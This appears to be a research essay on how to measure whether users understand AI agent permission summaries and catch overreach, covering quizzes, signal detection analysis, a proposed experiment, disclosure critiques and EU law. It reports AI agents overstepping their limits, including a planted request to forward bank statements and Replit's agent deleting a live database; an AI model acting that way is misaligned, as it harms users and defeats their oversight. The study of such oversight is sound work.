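Eye tracking is more precise because it shows which words a person looked at. It could have tested Felt and colleagues' suspicion that Android users read the large headings and skipped the labels underneath. But a long look at "Manage your email" could mean that the person is reading carefully or has no idea what the phrase means.

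### Recall and quizzes

A person can remember a sentence without understanding it. *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial* therefore measured recall and understanding on separate scales. For recall, participants answered nine questions, each with three possible answers, one of which matched the consent document exactly. For understanding, they had to pick the right interpretations from eight statements.

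Even the first scale was fairly easy, because the right answer was on the page. Applied Clinical Trials points out that multiple-choice questions test whether people recognise an answer, which is easier than remembering it unaided. Unaided recall matters when a permission lasts for weeks, because the user probably won't be looking at the summary when the agent acts.

People may forget what they agreed to even if they understood it at the time. In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, 95.1% of patients said they had generally understood a consent form with several parts. Depending on the part, 9.8% to 16.4% of their answers didn't match what they had signed, mostly because they left out something they had agreed to.

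One established quiz is the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, developed for cancer trials. Patients answer "disagree", "unsure" or "agree" to 20 statements about the trial, then rate their understanding of 14 aspects of it from one to five. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* describes this format and adapts the questions for patients who refused to take part. Researchers studying agents should also adapt their questions for people who refuse a permission, because these people may understand it better than those who accept, or may have refused because they misunderstood it.

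In a 2001 survey, 207 cancer patients who had recently joined trials completed the questionnaire. Their average knowledge score was 78 out of 100, while their median self-rated understanding was 89. The correlation between the two was 0.25, so self-ratings accounted for about 6% of the variation in knowledge. Some patients seemed to misread two questions about the whole trial as questions about their own treatment.

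A quiz about an agent could easily cause similar confusion. Respondents might take "Can the agent delete email?" to be about whether the software makes deletion possible, whether the user has allowed it, or whether the agent is likely to do it, so the quiz needs a separate question for each.

Average scores can also hide an important mistake. Emanuel and colleagues randomly assigned 334 US adults to read one of three consent forms for the same stroke-drug trial, then asked them 14 questions. People who read the original 21-page form got 66% right, compared with 79% for a simplified 14-page version and 69% for a three-page one. But only 31% of the original form's readers correctly identified the drug's most common risk, compared with 68% for the 14-page version. A user might likewise answer nine of ten questions correctly and still wrongly believe that an agent can't send email, so researchers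 should report results for the most important questions separately.

Guessing affects scores more in short quizzes. Someone who guesses every answer has about a 0.5% chance of getting at least five out of six questions right if each has four options, but an 11% chance if the questions are true-or-false. An "unsure" option reduces guessing. People may also know some answers already, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge about their own quiz, so a study needs a group that takes the quiz without seeing any summary.

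Whether participants expect a quiz also matters. Emanuel and colleagues told participants that the study would assess comprehension, while Ma and colleagues told parents that they were giving feedback on an app. A warned reader's score measures what people can learn from a text when they try, which is probably more than they learn when they just want to start using an app.

### Explaining it in one's own words

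Doctors use a method called teach-back to check what a patient has understood. The doctor explains something, asks the patient to explain it back and corrects any mistakes, repeating this as often as necessary. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, recommend starting with a phrase such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that the patient doesn't feel she is being tested.

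The usual alternative is to ask whether the patient has any questions. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* reports that 88% of research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding, but most of them did so by asking this question. People who have missed something important may not know to ask about it. Most consent screens for agents don't even ask if the user has questions, and simply end with an "Allow" button.

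Teach-back is also used to teach, and trials of it have had mixed results. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) describes a randomised trial at seven US medical centres for veterans. According to Seely and colleagues, patients who had to repeat the information back scored 71.4% on a later test, compared with 68.2% for the others, a gain of less than one correct answer on a test of 23 to 26 questions.

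*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed three interventions that quizzed volunteers and gave them feedback. Only one significantly improved understanding, raising scores from 69% to 89%, but participants retook the same quiz up to three times, so some may just have learned the answers. Scores rose by 10 and 11 points in the other two trials, which had only 32 and 24 participants and were too small to show that the method doesn't work.

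To measure how well a permission summary works, a researcher might ask someone who has seen it, "How would you tell a friend what this agent can do with your email, what it can't do, and how to stop it?" Only the first explanation counts, because any corrections from the researcher teach the person something new. Two scorers who don't know which summary the person saw could then check the answer against a list of facts. They should count false statements separately, because someone who talks for longer will probably mention more facts and make more mistakes.

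An answer such as "It can manage my email" should earn no credit, because it repeats the label without explaining it. Open-ended questions catch misunderstandings that the researcher didn't think to ask about, but they take time to score and favour articulate people. Someone may also leave out a fact because it seems too obvious to mention.

### Predicting what the agent may do

Another approach is to describe an action and ask whether the agent may take it. This resembles the invented situations in the South African study, which produced the lowest scores. For an inbox agent that may archive newsletters and write drafts but can't send anything, the questions might include:

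- Permitted: May it archive a shop's weekly newsletter without asking?
- Forbidden: May it reply to a dinner invitation and accept?
- Borderline: May it archive an email from your bank that advertises a new card and also announces higher overdraft fees?

To answer, the reader has to apply the summary to a case it doesn't mention, as she will have to when she uses the agent. The first two questions have definite answers if software enforces the limits, but the answer to the third depends on what counts as a newsletter.

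Borderline questions are useful, but researchers need to decide how to score them. For example, the maintenance skill that Wen and colleagues built for their students treats "related" actions as already approved. If readers are asked whether it would delete old test results, the correct answer is that nobody can tell from the instructions, and a reader who feels certain either way has misunderstood them. When well-informed judges disagree about a case, the summary is probably vague, and ordinary readers shouldn't lose marks for disagreeing about it.

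In some cases, researchers could run the agent twenty times and compare what it does with what people expected. This would measure how well people predict the agent's behaviour, not whether they know what they have allowed it to do. For example, a user may correctly believe that her agent is allowed to archive email from her bank but wrongly expect it to do so.

Even a perfect score on these questions doesn't show that she would stop a bad action, because in ordinary use she has to notice the problem without a question to prompt her.

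### Blocking a planted action

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of thing apart, separates the ability to recognise unwanted actions from the general willingness to block. It uses two formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the catch rate and F is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity (d′) is zero if someone blocks wanted and unwanted actions equally often, and rises as she gets better at telling them apart. The criterion (c) is positive if she leans towards allowing actions and negative if she leans towards blocking them.

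In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who approved every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the necessary actions:

d′ = z(0.596) − z(0.059) = 0.243 − (−1.563) ≈ 1.81

c = −½ × [0.243 + (−1.563)] ≈ 0.66

They could tell overreach from necessary actions fairly well, but they were biased towards allowing actions. With the same sensitivity and no such bias, they would have caught about 82% of the overreach but also blocked about 18% of the necessary actions.

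Leaning towards allowing isn't necessarily a mistake. The best criterion depends on how many actions are unwanted and what each kind of error costs:

best c = ln[((1 − u) × B) / (u × L)] / d′

Here u is the share of actions that are unwanted, B is how bad it is to block a wanted action, and L is how bad it is to allow an unwanted one. Seven of the 18 actions in the experiment were overreach, so if both errors were equally bad, the best criterion would be about 0.25. The group's 0.66 would be ideal if wrongly blocking an action were about twice as bad as wrongly allowing one.

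If only one action in a thousand is unwanted, and approving an unwanted action is as bad as rejecting a wanted one, someone with this sensitivity should approve almost everything. She would then catch only about 0.2% of the unwanted actions. Her bias towards approving would stop making sense only if approving an unwanted action were about a thousand times as bad as rejecting a wanted one.

### Reading these figures carefully

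Group figures only approximate how individuals perform. Suppose two people each have a sensitivity of 2, but one has a criterion of 0 and the other 1.5. The first catches 84% of unwanted actions and blocks 16% of wanted ones, while the second catches 31% and blocks 0.6%. If researchers average these rates and then apply the formula, they get a sensitivity of 1.58, which is too low for both.

Separate scores for each person are hard to calculate because many people will never block a wanted action, and z(0) is minus infinity. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of blocked actions and 1 to the total before calculating each rate, but the scores will still be imprecise with only a few actions per person.

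The result also depends on which actions count as unwanted. Without the call to the airport, which nearly everyone in Yan's study approved, the catch rate of participants who reviewed every action rises to 67.6% and their sensitivity to about 2.02. At the end of the session, Yan showed participants the actions that had gone ahead and asked whether each was fine, unwanted or something they weren't sure about. Researchers could use answers like these to decide which actions each person didn't want, though some people may defend an action simply because they approved it.

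False alarm rates should include only the requests that people decided. In Yan's automated-review group, the software approved eight of the eleven necessary actions without asking anyone. Overall, 3.1% of necessary actions didn't go ahead, but people blocked about 11% of the ones they saw. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 5.9% in the group that reviewed everything, because the software may have sent people the harder cases.

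### Why the catch rate isn't enough

A low catch rate can come from poor understanding or from a strong readiness to approve. The 13.6% in Anthropic's test could mean either, depending on the testers' unknown false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 | Testers couldn't tell dangerous commands from harmless ones |
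| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 | Testers could tell them apart to some extent |
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.09 | Testers could tell them apart well but approved nearly everything |

In the first case, clearer explanations might help. In the last, testers would mainly need a stronger reason to refuse.

But even a sensitivity of zero wouldn't prove that testers didn't understand the commands, because someone who clicks "Allow" without looking would get the same score. To distinguish inattention from a lack of understanding, researchers could later ask the same testers to read similar commands carefully and explain what each one does. Testers who can explain them well probably missed the dangerous command because they weren't paying attention.

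### Confidence and felt control

People's confidence that they understand something is a weak measure of whether they do. In the experiment by Emanuel and colleagues, 93% of those who read the original consent form felt well informed, compared with 96% of those who read each of the other two. Yet comprehension scores for the original and the 14-page version differed by almost 14 points.

Feeling in control is no better evidence that people are protected. Yan's rule-writers felt about as much in control as the other groups but let through more overreach. People may feel in control because they clicked the buttons, even if they didn't understand what they were allowing.

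Wen and colleagues surveyed 11 students before and after teaching them to evaluate skills. Before the activity, the students were most confident about deciding what should happen before someone installs a skill, yet only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions. Average confidence rose on all four questions. The averages ranged from 2.7 to 3.3 out of five before the activity and from 4.1 to 4.4 after it. Wen and colleagues treat this as a change in confidence because they didn't measure whether the students got better at judging skills.

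Confidence is more useful when people attach it to a particular prediction. Suppose a user says there is a 90% chance that her agent can't send email without asking. Researchers can calculate her Brier score, which is the squared difference between her stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). She scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

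With enough questions, researchers can also check whether a user is calibrated, or right as often as she expects to be. If she is 85% confident on average but gets 60% of the answers right, she is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Researchers can't score a confidence rating of four out of five this way, because it isn't an estimate of how often she will be right.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Someone who guesses on every yes-or-no question, says she is 50% confident and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore need to report both calibration and the share of correct answers.

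### A proposed experiment

The experiment proposed below would combine these measures to test whether a permission summary helps people understand an email agent and stop it from overreaching.

1. Researchers recruit adults who don't work in software and randomly assign them to see no summary, a manifest, or a manifest with examples. The manifest says that the agent can archive messages and write drafts, and must ask before doing anything else. The version with examples adds lines such as "It can archive a shop's newsletter, but it has to ask before replying to your landlord." The agent works in exactly the same way for everyone.
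2. Each person supervises the agent while it sorts an inbox prepared for the study. It makes about 30 requests, one of which is overreach: it asks to forward some bank statements to an address that has nothing to do with the task. The request comes at a random point, and the software prevents the messages from going anywhere. Participants earn a bonus that shrinks if the inbox ends up damaged, so they have something to lose.
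3. Afterwards, participants explain in their own words what the agent may do. They then judge twelve possible actions (four permitted, four forbidden and four borderline) and say how confident they are in each answer. None of these actions appears as an example in the manifest.
4. Participants use the agent for small tasks several times a week for four weeks, then repeat the test with a different overreach action and new questions.

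The questions come after the supervised work because participants who saw them first would know what to look for. The first round could still make people more careful four weeks later, so a random half of each group would skip it. Researchers could then check whether answering the questions changed how people behaved.

The examples follow a suggestion from Yan to show people typical actions that a rule would affect before they choose the rule. The group without a summary shows how much people can work out from common sense and the requests alone.

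The main outcome would be the share of people who block the overreach action in the first session. If 14% do so without a summary, roughly the rate in Anthropic's test, an increase to 24% would be worth detecting. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.14 × 0.86 + 0.24 × 0.76] / (0.24 − 0.14)² ≈ 237

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. About 240 people per group, or 720 in total, would be enough to compare one summary with no summary. With 50 people per group, about as many as Ma and colleagues had, the study would have the same chance of detecting an improvement only if the catch rate reached about 38%.

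Comparing all three groups with one another, and correcting for the three comparisons, raises the required number of participants to about 320 per group. If a quarter of participants drop out before the final session, researchers would need to start with more than 420 per group.

Each person would face only one overreach action per session, so researchers could calculate d′ for that test only for the group as a whole. They could still score the prediction questions for each person and see whether those who understood the limits better were more likely to block the overreach.

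If the examples improved people's predictions but not their catch rate, the main problem would probably be attention or motivation, and rewriting the summary further wouldn't help much. If catches and false alarms rose together while d′ stayed the same, the summary would have made people more suspicious without helping them tell good requests from bad ones. If people caught the overreach in the first session but missed it four weeks later, poor predictions in the later session would suggest that they had forgotten the limits, while good predictions would suggest that they still knew the limits but had stopped checking requests against them.

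## If few people read the summary, does it still serve a purpose?

A permission summary that hardly anyone reads can still be useful, mainly because other people can check it and software can enforce it. It helps the person who clicks "Allow" much less.

### A few careful readers

A few readers may be enough to protect everyone else. Economists call this the informed-minority hypothesis. Suppose a few customers read a contract and refuse to buy if the terms are bad. A seller that can't tell these customers from the rest has to offer everyone the same terms, and it may offer good ones to keep the readers. Felt and colleagues hoped that the few attentive Android users would protect the others in a similar way, by writing reviews.

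How many readers would this take? Suppose a product sells for p, and good terms cost the seller c per customer. A share r of customers read the terms and refuse to buy if they are bad, while everyone else buys regardless. For each potential customer, the seller earns p − c with good terms and (1 − r) × p with bad ones. Good terms are therefore more profitable if

r > c / p

If good terms cost a fifth of the price, more than a fifth of customers have to read them.

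This calculation simplifies one in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009), which also measured how many people read the licences. It used browsing records from 45,091 US households that visited the websites of 66 software companies in January 2007. Each company published its licence agreement but didn't make buyers open it. Of the roughly 40,700 shoppers who viewed at least five pages on a retailer's site, 49 opened the licence (0.12%). Of the 3,534 who started to pay, six opened it (0.17%).

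Even these few can't have read much, since they typically spent about half a minute on licences that averaged nearly 2,300 words and would take eight to ten minutes to read. The published version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covers 90 companies and again finds only one or two readers per thousand shoppers. The licences were easy to open, so it concludes that the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding them.

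The 2009 paper estimated the cost of good terms at about 20% of the software's price, based on what companies charged for a year of maintenance and support. At that cost, roughly one shopper in five would have to read the licence, about 200 times as many as did.

So readers probably weren't keeping software licences fair, but companies' concern for their reputations may have been. In an earlier analysis of 647 licences, Marotta-Wurgler found that almost all were harsher than the law's default rules, though not all were as harsh as the law allowed. Shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of those giving software away, which suggests they checked a little more when they had less reason to trust the seller.

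The formula requires fewer readers for some permissions than for software support. Suppose a $20 add-on for an agent requests access to the user's contacts but doesn't need it. If dropping the request costs the author one cent per customer, one reader per 2,000 customers is enough to make it worthwhile, and at least that share of the software shoppers were readers. If the author earns $2 per customer by selling the contacts, it takes one reader per ten customers. A few readers may therefore be enough to make authors drop careless requests, but not profitable ones.

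The argument also applies only to text that many people see. Everyone who installs an add-on gets the same manifest, so one careful reader can help the rest. But when an agent writes a plan for one person's trip to Lisbon, she is the only potential reader, and if she skips it, nobody else will catch any mistakes.

Professional reviewers can do more than ordinary customers, but their warnings help only if they reach people. Bakos and colleagues checked whether shoppers were learning about licences from 25 popular consumer and technology sites instead of from the licences themselves. In 148,552 browsing sessions, they found three visits to pages with information about licences.

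A marketplace can refuse to list a bad skill whether or not any customer reads a warning. A manifest is useful for this even if no user opens it. An auditor can compare it with what the skill does and treat a false entry as grounds for removal. Auditors currently have little to compare, since fewer than 3% of the skills that Pandey and colleagues examined had an accurate list of tools. Marketplaces could change that by requiring an accurate list.

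### Should disclosure give way to other protection?

Marotta-Wurgler drew a blunter conclusion from the licence data. In an interview with NYU Law Magazine, she called disclosure, at least in this context, "a complete failure in practice" and suggested it might be time to try something else.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reviewed research on laws that require one party to give another standard information before a decision, such as the terms of a loan or the risks of an operation. They found that these laws regularly failed, and argued that the approach is inherently prone to failure because it requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it properly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it well. A mistake by any of them can defeat the purpose.

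Better writing can't solve the whole problem, because people must divide their attention among many disclosures. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, The Regulatory Review, 2015) describes a US regulator that used experiments to improve its mortgage forms. The new forms did well in the laboratory, but a borrower completing a real mortgage receives at least 50 forms, and the regulator controls only one. Similarly, someone who connects an agent to five services sees a well-designed summary from the agent's maker and five consent screens from other companies.

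Ben-Shahar and Schneider think disclosure can do harm, which would be a reason for companies not to add it just in case. It takes attention away from more useful information and gives lawmakers an excuse not to attempt anything harder. It can also weaken protection people already have. US courts can strike out an oppressive contract term, often partly because the company hid it. If the company can produce a signed disclosure form, it can argue that it didn't hide the term, even if the customer never read the form.

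A permission summary that few people read risks shifting blame from the agent's maker to the user. If an agent deletes a folder, its maker can point to the line "Can manage your files" and the user's click, so the summary does more to protect the company than the user.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't reject all disclosure. They accept that Los Angeles County's hygiene grades, which restaurants display in their windows, seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to improve. A grade for how often an agent oversteps might work the same way. Grades would be less helpful for permissions, because people want different things. No single grade for "can send email" would suit both a user who wants her agent to send email and one who doesn't.

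In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Eric Orts replies that critics of disclosure ignore many cases where it seems to work. Some of his examples, such as passports and tax returns, have little to do with informing consumers. But he points out that having to report something can make a company examine itself. A firm that must publish its greenhouse gas emissions has to measure them first, and may then decide to cut them. Likewise, a developer who has to list every permission an add-on requests may notice that it doesn't need half of them, even if nobody reads the list.

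More importantly, a permission screen can let users change what an agent may do, whereas reading a mortgage form doesn't change the mortgage. Choosing "Drafts only", for example, can stop an agent from sending email. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique therefore applies most strongly to summaries that only describe an agent's access and offer "Allow" and "Cancel". Users might lose very little if the text were removed from such a screen, but without a control they would have one less way to limit the agent, even if most people never used it.

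### Making the company prove that people understood

*Defending Consent in Privacy Law* (Frischmann and Rajtmajer, 2026) proposes keeping consent but holding it to a stricter legal standard, called demonstrably informed consent. A company seeking consent would have to produce reliable evidence that the person understood the consequential terms. Showing her the terms and recording a click wouldn't be enough. The idea also appears in earlier work by Frischmann and Vardi, who wanted to abolish one-click contracts.

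Frischmann and Rajtmajer argue that consent has moral force only if the person giving it intends and understands it. They also think it is practical for companies to test users' understanding, because many already test their own staff at the end of online ethics courses.

The proposal's main benefit may be its effect on companies' incentives. At present, a vague permission has no downside for the company and leaves the user to work out what it means. If the company had to show that people understood "Manage your email", it would have a good reason to replace it with something easier to explain, such as "Write drafts". Users would benefit from the narrower permission even if they soon forgot the quiz.

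But the burden on users could be heavy. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the three designs that required a passing score excluded more than half of the parents. The standard doesn't require people to understand every clause, so a real test could be shorter.

The burden would also fall unevenly. Across the six designs, 11.8% of parents in the high-school education group passed the first time, compared with 32.1% of those with graduate degrees. The study was too small to measure this gap precisely. If the gap is real, a strict test would exclude the people who most need consent law's protection, or push them towards products without one.

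Companies could also get around the standard. A company that writes its own quiz can make it so easy that everyone passes, then use the results as evidence against customers who complain. Someone independent would have to write or check the questions.

It seems reasonable to require users to show that they understand the few permissions that are serious, lasting and rarely granted, such as letting an agent make payments without asking. It might be enough to ask them "What is the most the agent can spend?" and "Will it ask you first?" For everyday tasks, narrower permissions would probably protect people better than a quiz.

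### Predicting what the user would choose

If people can't be expected to answer every permission request, software could answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with choices about sharing data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*.

Researchers recruited 205 people in the US and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, such as a passport number with a travel service. They could choose to share always, share this once, refuse this once or never share. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

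People often overshared. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was needed, and about 38% of the time even when they recognised that it wasn't.

The researchers then built a model to predict the choices. One part was a language model that read a person's earlier answers and some facts about her, such as her age and how much she cared about privacy. The other part worked like a film recommendation system, using the answers of people with similar preferences.

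The combined model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had said never to share, and withheld 14.8% of the data they were happy to share. Restricting it to high-confidence predictions raised its accuracy to 94.4% but left 74.1% of the decisions to the user. Out of 1,000 requests, it would then decide 259 and get about 15 of those wrong.

About 69% of the decisions in the test were to share, so software that approved everything would have been right that often. The model's accuracy of 85.1% is clearly better. For a new user with no earlier answers, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than approving everything, but the model would still have protected most of the data that people wanted to keep private. One to four earlier answers raised its accuracy by about 11 points.

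The test also left out the answers that are hardest to automate. Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never", because the assistant can't infer from "this once" what to do next time. Participants gave one of those two answers to only about 45% of requests on average. For the rest, they wanted the assistant to ask again, and a model that decides for them would override that wish.

Predictions were least reliable for some of the most sensitive data. The model was right every time about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59% of the time about payment details. Most of its mistakes about payment details were refusals to share them, which are annoying but fairly safe. But for employment details and travel history, it shared 28.6% of the data that people wanted to withhold.

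Consent is something a person does, while a prediction of her choice is only evidence of what she would have done. If a friend orders the fish for you because you always have it, you haven't ordered anything, even if he is right and you are grateful. A user can, however, consent to the arrangement itself by telling the software to answer routine requests as she usually would. She would then need another permission summary explaining which requests count as routine, how often the software gets them wrong and how to reverse a decision, though she would have to read it only once.

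Another problem with copying people's choices is that the choices may be bad. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a model that always predicted "approve" would be 97% accurate and would never stop a dangerous command. Wu's participants often shared data that a task didn't need, and a model trained on their answers could learn to do the same. A good assistant should sometimes go against its user's habits, but it would then be applying somebody else's view of what is good for her rather than predicting her decision.

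Wu and colleagues still want the user to decide uncertain cases, take back permissions and correct the model. Prediction might work well for sorting requests, so that she sees fewer about hobbies and has more attention left for those about her bank details.

### Limits, undo and a record

The remaining option is to rely less on the decision to grant permission, whether the user or a model makes it. Software would enforce firm limits, the user could reverse most actions, and someone would check afterwards what the agent had done. The summary would record what the user and the company had agreed.

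*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that agents produce changes faster than people can review them, which puts pressure on companies to build security into a system's structure. It also warns that having one AI agent review another's work gives weaker protection than having one person review another's.

People still have to choose the limits, though. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that better algorithms alone can't solve agent security, because only the user has some of the necessary information. If a user asks an agent to "fix this bug", even a better model can't tell whether it may touch a live database unless the answer is somewhere it can see. But once the user says that the agent may read only one folder, ordinary software can check every attempt against that rule.

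Wang and colleagues support their argument with a review of 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 let users write rules. None used intent anchoring, in which a model compares each action with the user's original request. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that companies have learned from experience to keep people involved.

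That is weaker evidence than it seems. Companies may use approval prompts because they are cheap to build or because they shift responsibility to the user. Since April, Claude Code has also begun using an automated check to review most actions by default, and in Anthropic's own test that check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

Wang and colleagues' account of what goes wrong is more convincing. They find no method that gives strong protection with little effort from the user. Frequent prompts wear people out. Boundaries are less tiring, but they tend to widen because each click on "Always allow" adds a permission that nothing later removes. They attribute one serious accident to a boundary that was too wide: in July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a live database that it didn't need to change for its task.

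Suppose the user with the crowded inbox picks "Drafts only" until Friday. The software blocks sending and deletion, so she doesn't have to remember those limits. On Friday the agent's report lists 212 archived messages, nine drafts and nothing sent, with two archived messages from her bank at the top. She moves those two back to the inbox. Even if she never read the original summary closely, it limited what could go wrong, and she can now compare the report with it.

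A useful record would include the exact wording the user saw, the options she chose, the software version, the date and a log of what the agent did. An auditor could use it to find actions that broke the agreement. The company should also have to treat the record as a promise. Otherwise it will mostly help the company show that she clicked.

Reviewing a log after the task is too late for actions that can't be undone. If people don't read ten lines before a task, there is also no obvious reason to expect them to read a log of 212 archived messages afterwards, unless the report picks out the few that matter. Software would have to choose those messages, and it could miss important ones.

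### What the law asks

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a click counts as valid consent to the use of personal data only if the consent is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must give consent through a statement or a clear action, so a prediction of what she would have chosen doesn't count. A company that asks for consent in writing must use clear and plain language and keep the request distinct from other matters. She can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

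The company also has to be able to prove that she consented. Ma and colleagues point out that this means proving she gave consent, not that she understood particular terms. Requiring proof that her consent was informed would therefore go well beyond the GDPR.

The GDPR's rules on consent don't cover every permission screen either, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company may rely on another, such as the need to provide a service the user has asked for. A user who clicks "Allow" also can't consent on behalf of the other people whose names, plans and problems are in her inbox.

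Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

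Most personal agents fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to AI in certain regulated products and to listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. An agent that sorts email or books hotels isn't high-risk for that reason alone, but one that ranks job applicants generally is. The Act as passed in 2024 set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the dates in the current text may have changed.

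The warning about over-reliance is sensible but probably won't achieve much by itself. In the 2007 banking experiment, telling role players that their character worried about security didn't make them more likely to stop at a warning. A recruiter who approves an agent's rejections all afternoon may know that people over-rely on machines and still approve the next one without opening the application. For her oversight to be effective, her employer would have to give her enough time to read applications and the authority to overrule the agent. The employer could also include a few applicants whom the agent had wrongly rejected, to see whether she notices.
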